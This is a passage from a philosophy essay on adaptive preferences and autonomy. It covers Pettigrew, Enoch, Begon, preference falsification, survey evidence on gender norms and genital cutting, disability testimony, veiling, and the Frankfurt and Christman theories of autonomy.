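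### Pettigrew's objections

Richard Pettigrew doubts that a preference shaped by injustice always lacks autonomy. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), he describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his own problems. The man realises that he cannot end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and would now choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia alone. Oppression caused this adaptation, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

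Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own, since he knows why he joined the group and values it anyway. But Enoch has not worked out what it takes to make a preference one's own, so this answer relies on the least developed part of his theory.

Pettigrew also thinks the criterion may be circular. He imagines a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward self-interest. Women grow up moderately altruistic, men grow up moderately self-centred, and everyone gets the kind of life they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, which, according to Enoch, depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that nothing would settle the question, even for someone who knew everything else about the society.

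Enoch anticipated part of this when he said that the injustice cannot consist in the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. If the law bars women from other work, or families give girls less food than boys, people can call this unjust without first deciding whether women's wants are their own. The circle is a problem mainly for someone who judges a society by whether its members get what they want, which is close to the first premise of the sceptical argument about Mara. Other people can use Enoch's criterion, but they have to decide what women are owed before they can say whether women's approval is autonomous.

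In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew asks instead how unjust pressure produces a preference. Suppose your family used to punish you whenever you sought anything for yourself, so you came to want only what others want, and you now offer a guest an ornament for that reason. Or suppose you agree to risky surgery because everything you have read and heard has taught you that only productive lives are valuable. Pettigrew thinks the guest who takes the ornament and the surgeon who operates both do some wrong, even though you sincerely endorse the preferences you acted on.

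Pettigrew contrasts these cases with Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from a partner and society. While raising the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond, and begins to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, the consent is fully effective. He explains the difference by how much room each kind of pressure leaves for agency. The threat of punishment leaves little room to decide what to want. One-sided information may leave room, but it takes away resources a person needs to decide, such as other ways of thinking. Holt, by contrast, spent years attending to the child and was free to make up their own mind about parenthood.

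On this view, we need to know how the hungry mother came to want so little. Her father may have slapped her when she reached for more food, or she may never have heard of a good mother who ate her fill. If she instead came to love watching her sons eat, her case would be more like Holt's.

Holt's case is less clear than Pettigrew suggests, because Holt paid close attention to parenthood but not to the childless life it replaced. Like Elster's farm labourer, Holt may have learned something or just got used to a new life. Mara has paid close attention to running a household for decades, so Pettigrew's account may support her claim to love that life. It gives less support to her low opinion of schools, which she has never attended.

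People outside philosophy may not share the view that such preferences lack autonomy. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* reports a survey that used a story about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adaptive attitudes, but tended to see them as rational, free and reflective of who she is. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Their responses varied with their gender and political orientation, but not with the story's cultural setting.

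This does not refute Enoch, because his argument is about when a preference has a certain kind of value, not how people use the word "free". The tendency to blame the woman supports his decision to treat responsibility as a separate question. He insists that when injustice makes a choice less autonomous, the fault lies in the person's situation, not in her.

### Begon on what the criterion is for

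Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that critics who find the term insulting have run together two uses of it. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. She would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then wanted. A preference is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. Begon gives examples of all four combinations:

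| | Poor guide to the person's interests | Poor guide to what people are owed |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who does not want to be freed | Yes | Yes |
| Aesop's fox | Yes | No |
| A mother who goes hungry to feed her children | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

The mother in the third row is making a reasonable choice in a bad situation. She may care more about her children's health than her own, or she may expect them to look after her when she is old. But her choice is no reason to give less food or health care to her, or to women who would choose differently. When deciding what women are owed, an official can therefore ignore her preference without suggesting that she reasons badly.

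For Begon, a preference is justice adaptive if the person formed it without a minimum level of the central capabilities. A woman who never had the chance of anything but poverty may have a justice-adaptive preference for it, while a monk who chose poverty when he had other options does not. The minimum depends on what people can reasonably expect at the time. Begon says a person in the sixteenth century could have had the same poor health as an Indian widow in 1944, and the same attitude to it, without having a justice-adaptive preference, because only the widow was denied something people of her time were owed.

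Begon developed this test partly to answer the complaint that Nussbaum's approach dismisses disabled people who value their lives. It also partly answers Terlazzo's objection. Nussbaum seems to require people to value an opportunity before their opinion of it can count, but Begon requires only that they have had it. If Mara had been free to go to school and still thought it worthless for women, her opinion would count in deciding what girls are owed. Because she was not free to go, she has no say in whether schooling belongs on the list. Begon accepts this because she thinks it would be wrong to drop an opportunity from the list only because people who never had it do not value it.

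The footballer's preference is at worst bad for him, and whether it is bad may depend on when in his life it is judged. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo 2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. The footballer might be glad at forty that he became a contented coach, even if he dreaded the prospect at eighteen.

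### Whether adaptation itself matters

The criteria differ most over the mother who marries off her daughter. These are their verdicts on whether each preference is suspect:

| | Footballer | Mother who eats last | Mother who marries off her daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khader | No | Yes, if she might be persuaded to change | Disputed |
| Terlazzo | No | Yes, unless she would keep it after reflecting in better circumstances | Yes, since she would not want the marriage in better circumstances |
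| Enoch | No, unless an injustice kept him from playing | Yes, if injustice towards her shaped it | No |
| Begon, on what people are owed | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns could lend some support to Dorsey's complaint that philosophers treat adaptation as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or the personal good. The footballer and the hungry mother have both adapted, but only the mother's case is worrying, so adaptation cannot explain the difference. Khader, Enoch and Begon all seem to support Dorsey too, since they explain what is wrong with the mother's preference by her hunger, by injustice or by a lack of opportunity. Enoch's criterion does not require adaptation, because someone could shape a person's preferences unjustly without closing off any of her options.

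The best reply to Dorsey comes from Enoch's discussion of whether adapting is irrational. A good reason to want something is normally a fact about that thing, such as how it tastes. The fox has learned nothing about how the grapes taste. He benefits from no longer wanting them, but that is a fact about his state of mind. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered to pay you for believing it. The money might make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the stars. If this is right, there is something wrong with adaptation in itself, including the footballer's, because he thinks less of playing for a reason that has nothing to do with what playing is like.

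The fault may be slight, and adapting may still be the best thing for him to do. Enoch acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are always the wrong kind, and he denies that they make a preference less autonomous.

Dorsey therefore seems right about authority, since the footballer's adaptation gives nobody a reason to overrule his choice of career. But adaptation does affect how useful his preference is as evidence. If he would have come to prefer coaching whatever playing was like, we can learn little from his preference about which life is better.

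### Applying the criteria to a whole culture

In Mara's district, it would be simplest to follow Dorsey, ignore how the women came to approve of the rule, and ask directly whether it is good for girls. But we would need a way to answer that question without relying on the women's approval.

Khader would not judge the district's culture as a whole. If people fail to want their own good only in some matters, the women could be right about most of their customs and wrong about schooling. That depends on whether basic flourishing includes an education, which her deliberately vague idea of flourishing may not settle. Terlazzo would want the women to have more room to reconsider. If they had it and still approved, she would not let the state call them mistaken.

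Pettigrew's essay suggests looking at how the district passes on its values. Women in two districts could approve equally of the same rule. Parents in the first might punish girls who ask about school, while parents in the second might send girls to stay with relatives in a town where girls study, and let them decide what to think. The women's approval would carry more authority in the second district.

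If no girl in the district has ever been free to go to school, Begon's test excludes every woman's low opinion of schooling from the discussion of what girls are owed, even if all the women have good reasons for their opinions, given the lives open to them. The test would still let each woman decide for herself whether to take a class.

Enoch's criterion has a more awkward result, because it normally counts an injustice against a preference only if the injustice wrongs the person who holds that preference. If the rule wrongs the women of the district, their approval of it loses some of its claim to respect, while their brothers' approval may keep all of it. But the brothers have never lived as women under the rule, so they know less about how it affects women. An official who discounted the women's approval because they had suffered an injustice could end up listening mainly to the men.

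## When acceptance is only professed, and when outsiders misread it

The criteria for suspect preferences all assume that the women of Mara's district mean what they say, but some may not. A woman who tells a visiting official that girls belong at home may be thinking of her mother-in-law, who is listening in the next room. If he writes down "approves", he has mistaken compliance for approval. He can also make the opposite mistake by attributing a woman's approval to her upbringing when she has good reasons that he has not noticed. It is hard to guard against both mistakes, because as he gets better at finding hidden dissent, it becomes easier to disbelieve a woman who is content.

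### Public and private opinions

The economist Timur Kuran named the first problem *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A person's *private preference* is what she would express without social pressure, and her *public preference* is what she conveys to other people. She falsifies her preference when she chooses a public one that differs from the private one. Unlike the fox, who fools himself, she knows what she wants and misleads only her audience. If Mara's cousin had still longed for school at twelve, and laughed at schoolgirls only to please her father, her wants would not have adapted.

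Kuran used the idea to explain why regimes that look secure can collapse within weeks. People will criticise a regime openly once enough others do, but some need more fellow critics than others. Suppose that nine of the ten women in a village privately oppose a rule. The first will say so even if nobody else does. The second and third will each speak up if two others already have, the fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The first woman speaks, nobody joins her, and a visitor counts one critic in ten. Then the second woman quarrels with her in-laws and cares less what they think, so one other critic is now enough for her. She speaks up, which brings in the third woman, then the fourth, and soon the village has nine open critics, although nobody has changed her mind about the rule.

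The political scientist James Scott described a similar gap among slaves, serfs and peasants. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he used the term *public transcript* for what the weak and the powerful say in front of each other, and *hidden transcript* for what each group says out of the other's hearing. Scott had earlier lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village, where the poor were polite to rich landowners but mocked them as misers in private.

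Scott separated two claims about people who seem to accept their place. One is that they believe in the values that justify it, and the other is that they merely think it inevitable. He thought the first was nearly always wrong and had doubts about the second, but allowed some exceptions. People may sincerely support a system if most of those at the bottom can expect to rise, as young people under the authority of their elders usually can. Mara may be in that position, since a young wife who obeys her mother-in-law will probably have a daughter-in-law of her own one day.

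People who complain in private do not always reject the culture's standards, either. The poor villagers mostly accused the rich of neglecting duties of generosity that the rich themselves professed. Similarly, a woman who says behind her father's back that he was mean about her wedding has not objected to keeping girls at home. An observer who thinks deference is always an act may also take silence as further proof. To avoid that, researchers have to give people a safe way to disagree and see whether they use it.

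### Saudi men and their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Few Saudi women worked outside the home at the time, and husbands commonly made the final decision about whether their wives did. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area and answered anonymously on their phones, in chairs that faced different ways so that they could not see each other's screens.

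In the survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, although a typical man knew about half the people in the room.

The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and asked what their wives had done since.

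| | Not shown the figures | Shown the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. But the other differences suggest that some men had been acting on a false idea of what their neighbours thought.

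Few of these men seem to have lied about their opinions, but they had mostly kept quiet about them. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% supported women's right to work when asked directly, and 80% did when the question was designed to hide each man's answer. Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives badly misjudged other men's opinions, while men who often discussed it were nearly right. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others do not.

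People can misjudge each other's views even when no one is afraid to speak. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most men and most women supported women's freedom to work, and people underestimated that support. This seems to be mainly because people overestimate how common minority opinions are and exaggerate the differences between men and women. Some underestimation is also unavoidable where support is close to unanimous, as in Norway, because a wrong guess can hardly be too high.

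The men in Riyadh held the power over the decision, so their opinions do not show whether Saudi women had accepted staying at home. Better evidence comes from another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls. When the company first told women that 82% of young married men supported women's right to work, the share rose by 15 percentage points. These women had earlier shown interest in working from home, so they may not be typical. Still, someone who saw only the 18% figure might have concluded that the women liked being at home enough to give up money for it. As Baber argued about Nussbaum's cases, a choice shows only how a person ranks the options she thinks she has.

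Later research makes it harder to say that Saudis secretly reject their culture's view of women. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, found the same hidden support for women's right to work among 477 university students. But 86% of the men and 77% of the women also thought that family life suffers when a mother works full time. The students judged one another's views on this fairly accurately, though they had misjudged one another's support for women working. Correcting that mistake did not make them more positive about the effects on families, and it made them more negative on one related question.

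### Asking about genital cutting

Many people who live with female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons, say they want it to end, even though it seems to be a clear case of people defending a custom that harms them. UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026) puts the share at nearly two-thirds of the population in countries where the practice is prevalent. UN News' *Majority oppose female genital mutilation in countries where practice persists* (2016) reported about two-thirds a decade earlier. The similar figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because the latest surveys date from different years in different countries, as UNICEF's *Female genital mutilation country profiles* (2026) warns.

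Men do not seem to be the main defenders of female genital cutting. According to UNICEF's *Engaging Boys and Men to End Female Genital Mutilation* (2023), male opposition within the communities that practise it equals or exceeds female opposition in most of the countries that have figures.

These surveys ask people directly, and someone may hesitate to tell a stranger that she supports an illegal practice or opposes one her neighbours expect. A *list experiment* lets her answer without directly stating her view of the practice. Researchers show a random half of the respondents a few harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about half of the people agree with the sensitive one.

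Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting*, used this method with 1,620 adults in rural Ethiopia, where cutting has been illegal since 2004. Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2024), in *What one thinks, what one says and what one does*, used it with 1,200 men in Bamako, the capital of Mali, which has no law against cutting. People's direct answers were misleading in both places, but in opposite directions:

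| | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in rural Ethiopia, for a daughter or daughter-in-law | 8% | 22% |
| Men in Bamako, for their own daughter | 75% | 54% |

Bertelli and colleagues suggest that the law explains the difference, because it affects which answer people think is acceptable. De Cao and Lutz (2018), in *Sensitive survey questions*, also found that direct questions in Ethiopia understated support by about 10 percentage points. But a rural district and a capital city differ in more than their laws, so two countries are not enough to show that the law explains the difference.

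In the Ethiopian survey, people who had been to school hid their support most. Only 5% of them supported cutting when asked directly, compared with an estimated 24% in private. Researchers who relied on the direct answers might have concluded that schools had changed people's minds, when schools had mainly taught them what to say. Among adults aged 18 to 25, support was about the same either way, at 7% when asked directly and an estimated 8% in private. The private estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that their opposition was a pretence.

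People do not always misjudge their neighbours' views. *Shifting perceptions of female genital cutting in a Swedish migration context* compared Swedish Somalis' own views with what they thought most Somali men in Sweden believed, and reports that the two matched for 88% of participants, against the 74% expected by chance.

### Whether culture has captured people's wants

About nine in ten women in Mali have undergone genital cutting, but the lists suggest that almost half the men in Bamako do not want it for their daughters. If growing up with the custom were enough to make people want it, nearly all of these men would. This seems to count against the sceptical argument, which depends on people approving of their culture whatever it is like.

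Private dissent also means that people's private opinions can be better evidence than their public statements. If women are afraid to object to a rule, their public approval may be no evidence that the rule is good. Their private approval can still be evidence, even though it comes from women with the same upbringing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 would privately approve of a good rule and 50 in 100 of a bad one. Private approval is then 1.8 times as likely if the rule is good, so it is weak evidence in the rule's favour.

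A list experiment estimates opinion in a group, so it can't show whether Mara is sincere. That protects the women who answer it, but the official still has to judge whether she means what she says. If she endorses the rule in public to keep her family's goodwill, he could harm her by announcing that she doesn't believe in it.

Private approval may also have adapted. A list experiment removes the fear of an interviewer but not the influence of what a person learned as a child. Women often report more acceptance of partner violence than men do, especially where it is most common. *He for she?*, a study of men's attitudes in northern Tanzania, suggests that women may have absorbed harmful norms or that men may hide their real views from interviewers. In Bamako, direct questions understated men's support for violence against a disrespectful wife by about ten percentage points, so hidden views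 may explain some of the gap, and adaptation could explain the rest.

### Disabled people's testimony

Outsiders have also made the opposite mistake of disbelieving sincere approval, most often about disability. For *The disability paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although many outsiders would have expected their lives to be miserable.

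The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that disabled people are as satisfied as others. But Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, describes a growing body of evidence that they rate their welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. The answers Albrecht and Devlieger collected are also more believable because people who rated their lives poorly often mentioned pain, exhaustion or loss of control over their bodies. If all the respondents had adapted so completely that they would call any life good, pain should have made little difference.

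A sceptic can still say that satisfied disabled people have adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects in *The Minority Body* (2016) that dismissing their testimony because disability must be bad for them assumes what the testimony disputes. The same reasoning would let someone who thinks it is bad to be gay dismiss the testimony of every contented gay person. Barnes argues that being disabled is a way of being different that does not by itself make a person worse off, though society may make it harder.

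Her objection is strongest against people who identify adaptive preferences by their content, as Nussbaum does. Someone who looks for a fault in how a preference arose doesn't have to assume that disability is bad, but does have to show the fault, and pointing to the disability is not enough. Disabled people may even have more relevant experience. A woman who became blind at thirty has lived both with and without sight, while a sighted person who dreads blindness has only lived with sight. Elster's problem with the farm labourer still applies to the blind woman, since she may have learned that blindness is compatible with a good life or may just have got used to it.

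Barnes's own test treats a preference as suspect if there is "a clear disconnect" between it and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. If a woman says she wants to stay with a violent husband but is terrified whenever he comes home, her preference would fail the test. Begon thinks the test misses people who have absorbed milder forms of sexism so thoroughly that nothing in their lives conflicts with them. She also points out that people can be anxious about things they really want, as many new parents are about having a child.

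Begon thinks no single test could work, because the right test depends on what the testimony is used for. She considers a disabled person who decides against university because universities treat disabled people badly. The decision is sensible and a good guide to the person's interests as things stand. But an official would be wrong to conclude that disabled people do not want higher education. The person might well prefer an accessible university, and would say so if asked. Asking would not reveal the problem, though, if the person had come to think that university is not for people like them. Begon would then still trust the person about what suits them now, but not about what disabled people are owed.

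This gives disabled people's testimony considerable weight without making it decisive on every question. Begon uses deafness to show how limited the doubts about such testimony can be. A deaf person might prefer a life without music because of influences she would disown if she knew of them. Her preference would be a poor guide to her own good, but Begon sees no injustice as long as the deaf person can enjoy other kinds of art. Begon adds that hearing people's tastes are probably no better in this respect.

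### Women who veil

The philosopher Uma Narayan thinks Western feminists often misread women in other cultures. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she discusses the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi Muslim community in Delhi, who lived largely in seclusion and veiled when they went out. They complained that the veil was uncomfortable and that seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also valued the respectability these practices gave them and took pride in their modesty. They were neither prisoners, who obey only because others force them, nor "dupes of patriarchy", who have accepted everything their culture taught them, though outsiders tend to see such women as one or the other.

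Narayan describes the women as facing a bundle of things they wanted and things they did not, which no woman could separate by herself. Veiling was their side of a bargain. Narayan argues that others should treat a normal adult's choice as her own unless someone has literally coerced her, and should not force women out of a bargain because they dislike its terms.

A critic can accept all this and still ask who set the terms. Each woman who veils to protect her reputation makes an unveiled neighbour more conspicuous. Many sensible bargains may therefore sustain a custom that most of the women would drop if they could all do so at once. Narayan has good reason to respect each woman's choice, but the choices do not show that the women approve of the bundle. She can agree with much of this, since she objects to coercing women, not to improving their options.

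The women in *Politics of Piety* (2005), by the anthropologist Saba Mahmood, are harder to describe as bargaining. In the 1990s Mahmood spent two years with a movement of women in Cairo who met in mosques to study scripture and train themselves in piety. One told her that she was not naturally shy but had set out to become shy by acting that way, because she had come to see shyness as a religious duty. In Elster's terms, this deliberate change is character planning rather than sour grapes.

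Mahmood argues that scholars who look for women's agency only in resistance to male authority will miss it in these women, who used it to meet a demanding standard they accepted. Piety could also bring them into conflict with men. One woman, Abir, continued her religious studies despite her husband's objections, and defended them by appealing to duties that he, as a Muslim, also had to recognise. But Mahmood acknowledges that the same reasoning would have helped Abir little where religious teaching supported her husband.

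Mahmood's account rebuts the view that the women were passive, but it does not explain where their wish to be shy came from. Nor is their hard work at becoming shy evidence that shyness is worth having. Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife also works to suppress an unwelcome inclination, and her effort does not show that obedience is good for her. Mahmood could reply that this objection demands a kind of independence from tradition that secular liberals prize and these women do not. That reply is fair if the question is whether others should respect the women's way of life, but it does not settle whether that way of life serves them.

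It is also unclear how widely Mahmood's findings apply. Samuli Schielke, an anthropologist who studied young men in a northern Egyptian village, argued in *Being Good in Ramadan* (2009) that research on committed activists makes religious life look more consistent than it usually is. The men he knew were devout during Ramadan and much less strict for the rest of the year. The women in Mahmood's study had chosen to attend lessons, in a city where they could see other women living differently. Their approval deserves more trust than that of a woman who has veiled since childhood in a village where everyone does, and it is weak evidence of what she thinks.

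### The critics' own preferences

If living under a norm makes people's approval of it suspect, then the critics' approval of their own norms is suspect too. Suppose the official who visits Mara works seventy hours a week, sees his children on Sundays and says he would not have it any other way. His teachers praised effort, his colleagues admire long hours, and his office promotes nobody who goes home at five. His wife diets constantly and colours her hair, and says she does it for herself. Both grew up among people who rewarded these preferences, and neither has seriously tried living differently.

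Begon accepts much of this charge. She thinks nearly everyone has some preferences whose real causes are hidden from them, so having one doesn't mean someone is unusually foolish. In her view, oppressed people differ from others because their circumstances deny them things they are owed.

Nussbaum had considered a version of the charge in *Sex and Social Justice* (1999): Americans who diet to meet a standard of beauty have no business criticising genital cutting. She replied that adults usually choose to diet and can stop, while cutting is irreversible and often forced on children too young to consent. The political philosopher Clare Chambers answered in *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008) that these differences do not protect every Western practice from criticism. Breast implants require surgery and carry health risks, and she argued that many women have them to meet a standard that burdens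 women more than men. She thought a liberal state could have grounds to ban them.

Nussbaum's reply works for cutting because it depends on what the practice does to children, so it would work just as well if every adult involved had formed her preferences perfectly. It does not give the official a reason to discount Mara's approval of the rule. He may be able to show that the rule deprives her daughters of an education they are owed, while his long hours make him give up only something he was free to keep. That would be a good reason to treat the rule differently from his job. But if he distrusts Mara's opinion merely because the people around her taught her to admire what she admires, he should also distrust his opinion of his working hours.

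## Whether reflection can escape the upbringing that formed it

Suppose the official who has begun to distrust his opinion of his working hours thinks about it for a weekend. He decides that he wants to work seventy hours a week and is glad to be a man who wants this. Many philosophers would say that the wish is then his own, however he came by it. But his teachers and colleagues taught him what kind of man to admire, so they may have determined his conclusion before he began to reflect.

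### Wanting to want something

The best-known version of this view is Harry Frankfurt's (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who always give in to their craving. One hates his craving. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants to act on theHis desire to stay off it. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move one to act a *second-order volition*. The other addict has none. He may have conflicting desires, and he may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, a term he also applies to animals and very young children. Only the addict who hates his craving can say that he takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with his desire to stay off it.

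In a passage Colburn quotes, Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. He added that this reflection must be free of subversion by others, for instance through hypnosis, but he had no general account of which influences subvert it. Colburn tried to supply part of one with his independence condition.

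These theories place no limits on what an autonomous person can want, and many feminist philosophers have welcomed that. They had suspected that autonomy was an ideal for self-made men. The magazine The Philosopher repeats their observation that the "autonomous" man can spend his life thinking only because someone else cooks his meals. On Frankfurt's view, Mara can be as free in running a household as the official is in running his office.

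### The regress

If a man wants to be someone who wants to work, someone could ask whether he wants to want that, and then ask the same about his answer. Frankfurt saw that these questions have no natural end, and joked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from continuing them. His solution was that a person can identify decisively with a desire. If the man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has decided that no further question about it remains.

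In his essay in the collection, Watson replies that second-order desires are still only desires. Bringing them into a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special authority, and a person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his craving. If being decisive just means refusing to form higher desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. Frankfurt later added that the person must be satisfied with the higher desire, which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains as having no aversion to it at a still higher level. This ends the series less arbitrarily, but a thorough upbringing is likely to make someone satisfied with her desires.

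Watson instead distinguishes what people want from what they value, meaning the principles and aims they would defend when calm and honest with themselves. He thinks upbringing can leave people with wants that they do not value. Someone may feel guilty about moving away from his family, or recoil from divorce, without seeing any good reason to stay. A woman in Mara's district might likewise feel ashamed whenever she opens a book and think the shame is silly. But Mara would defend the rule even when calm and honest with herself, so Watson's distinction gives no reason to doubt that her approval is her own.

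In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to love the place it has assigned them. Watson suggests that such people might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and admits in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem. Someone could solve the regress completely, explaining why a person's highest attitudes represent her point of view, and still not address how Huxley's citizens acquired theirs.

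### The wife who does not want to wash the dishes

Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife who wishes she did not mind washing the dishes is a problem for Elster's account and a greater one for Dworkin's. Under Dworkin's definition, the wife exercises her autonomy by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she acted on that reluctance and tried to revise her ideal of a good wife.

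This does not mean that lower desires are generally freer. A man whose parents taught him to despise a neighbouring caste may still flinch when one of its members sits beside him, and badly want to stop. The flinch, his lower reaction, comes from his training, while his higher wish to stop seems more his own.

Readers' own values may also influence their verdicts on both cases. The psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people tend to identify someone's "true self" with whichever side of him they approve of. A traditional neighbour might see the wife's reluctance as laziness and her wish to overcome it as her true self. Friedman's case still establishes that a higher-level attitude is not necessarily more a person's own than a lower-level one. To decide which of the wife's desires is more her own, we would need to know how she came to have each of them.

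### Learning where a desire came from

The philosopher John Christman makes that history part of his theory. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats his approach and Frankfurt's as different responses to the regress. Frankfurt relies on how a person's attitudes fit together, while Christman, like Dworkin, relies on the process that formed them.

Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's early account of autonomy. A person is autonomous in having a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and she must be at least minimally rational.

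Mara's cousin may well fail this test. At nine she longed to go to school, and if she had noticed her father's displeasure turning her against it, she might have fought the change. Mara passes more easily. At six she had no standards except those her family was giving her, so she seems to have had no basis for resisting their influence.

The philosopher Paul Benson raised this objection with a more familiar example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes. An eighteen-year-old student has good marks, many friends and an active life, but regularly feels bad because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson thinks the norms behind this are so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them.

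Christman revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), and Quante quotes the new conditions in *Autonomous by default* (2012). We now imagine the person reflecting on a commitment repeatedly, in varied circumstances, with an adequate account of its history and nothing distorting her reflection. She is autonomous if she would not be *alienated* from the commitment, that is, if she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. This is an improvement, because an adult looking back has more to judge with than a six-year-old.

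Christman does not require that people be able to give up their commitments. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks this would be unrealistic because some commitments define people completely. Copp also accepts the influence of upbringing in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*. He argues that children do not choose their values, but that without other people's influence they might have had none, and that raising a child creates someone capable of autonomy.

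Quante finds it unclear how much alienation Christman has in mind. If only a deep and violent rejection counts, the test is too weak, since a woman could be quite unhappy with a commitment and still pass. If any discomfort counts, hardly anyone is autonomous, the same fault Christman found with Frankfurt. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a reason to doubt it. That would put the burden of proof on the official instead of on Mara, but the official would still need to know what counts as a good reason to doubt her autonomy.

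A thorough upbringing is the hardest case for Christman. Suppose two districts teach girls the same rule, one carelessly and the other thoroughly. When the women learn how they came to accept the rule, 30 in 100 feel alienated in the careless district, but only two in 100 do in the thorough one. By Christman's test, 70 in 100 women are autonomous supporters of the rule in the careless district and 98 in 100 are in the thorough one, although the thorough district did more to determine what its women think.

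Christman could reply that thorough teaching distorts reflection. But every upbringing supplies the standards people reflect with, so if supplying them counts as distortion, nobody is autonomous. If only punishing questions or hiding alternatives counts, a district could avoid both and still produce women who would approve of the rule whether or not it was good for them. Mara's openness with her younger daughter was an example.

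### Self-trust and oppressive norms

Other philosophers have looked at how a person regards herself. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her outbursts as signs of mental illness. She trusts him and the medicine of her day, so she concludes, for what seem to her good reasons, that she is unstable. She can still reason well, and she did not resist the change in her opinion of herself. But she no longer thinks she is fit to answer for her actions, and Benson concludes that autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth. Allen's *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* defends theories like Christman's against this case by giving self-esteem a role in them.

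The philosopher Andrea Westlund judges whether people are self-governing by their readiness to answer critics. She imagines two religious women who both accept a subordinate place. Only one is prepared to respond to people who question it, though their arguments do not convince her, and Westlund considers that woman self-governing.

These conditions would pick out a woman in the district who answers every question by telling the official to ask her husband, but not Mara, who is sure of herself and will defend the rule to anyone. Her confidence may even come from living up to the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the student, who may be trying to raise her sense of self-worth by meeting the fashion industry's standards and may be quite able to defend them.

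Natalie Stoljar, a philosopher who writes on autonomy and oppression, thinks that whether a preference is autonomous depends partly on the content of the norms that shaped it. In *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Lee quotes what Stoljar calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". A standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. When she forms interests of her own, she counts them as less important than his. She does all this without any inner conflict, so Frankfurt would seem to have to call her autonomous, but Stoljar thinks that a lack of inner conflict cannot make preferences shaped by oppressive norms autonomous.

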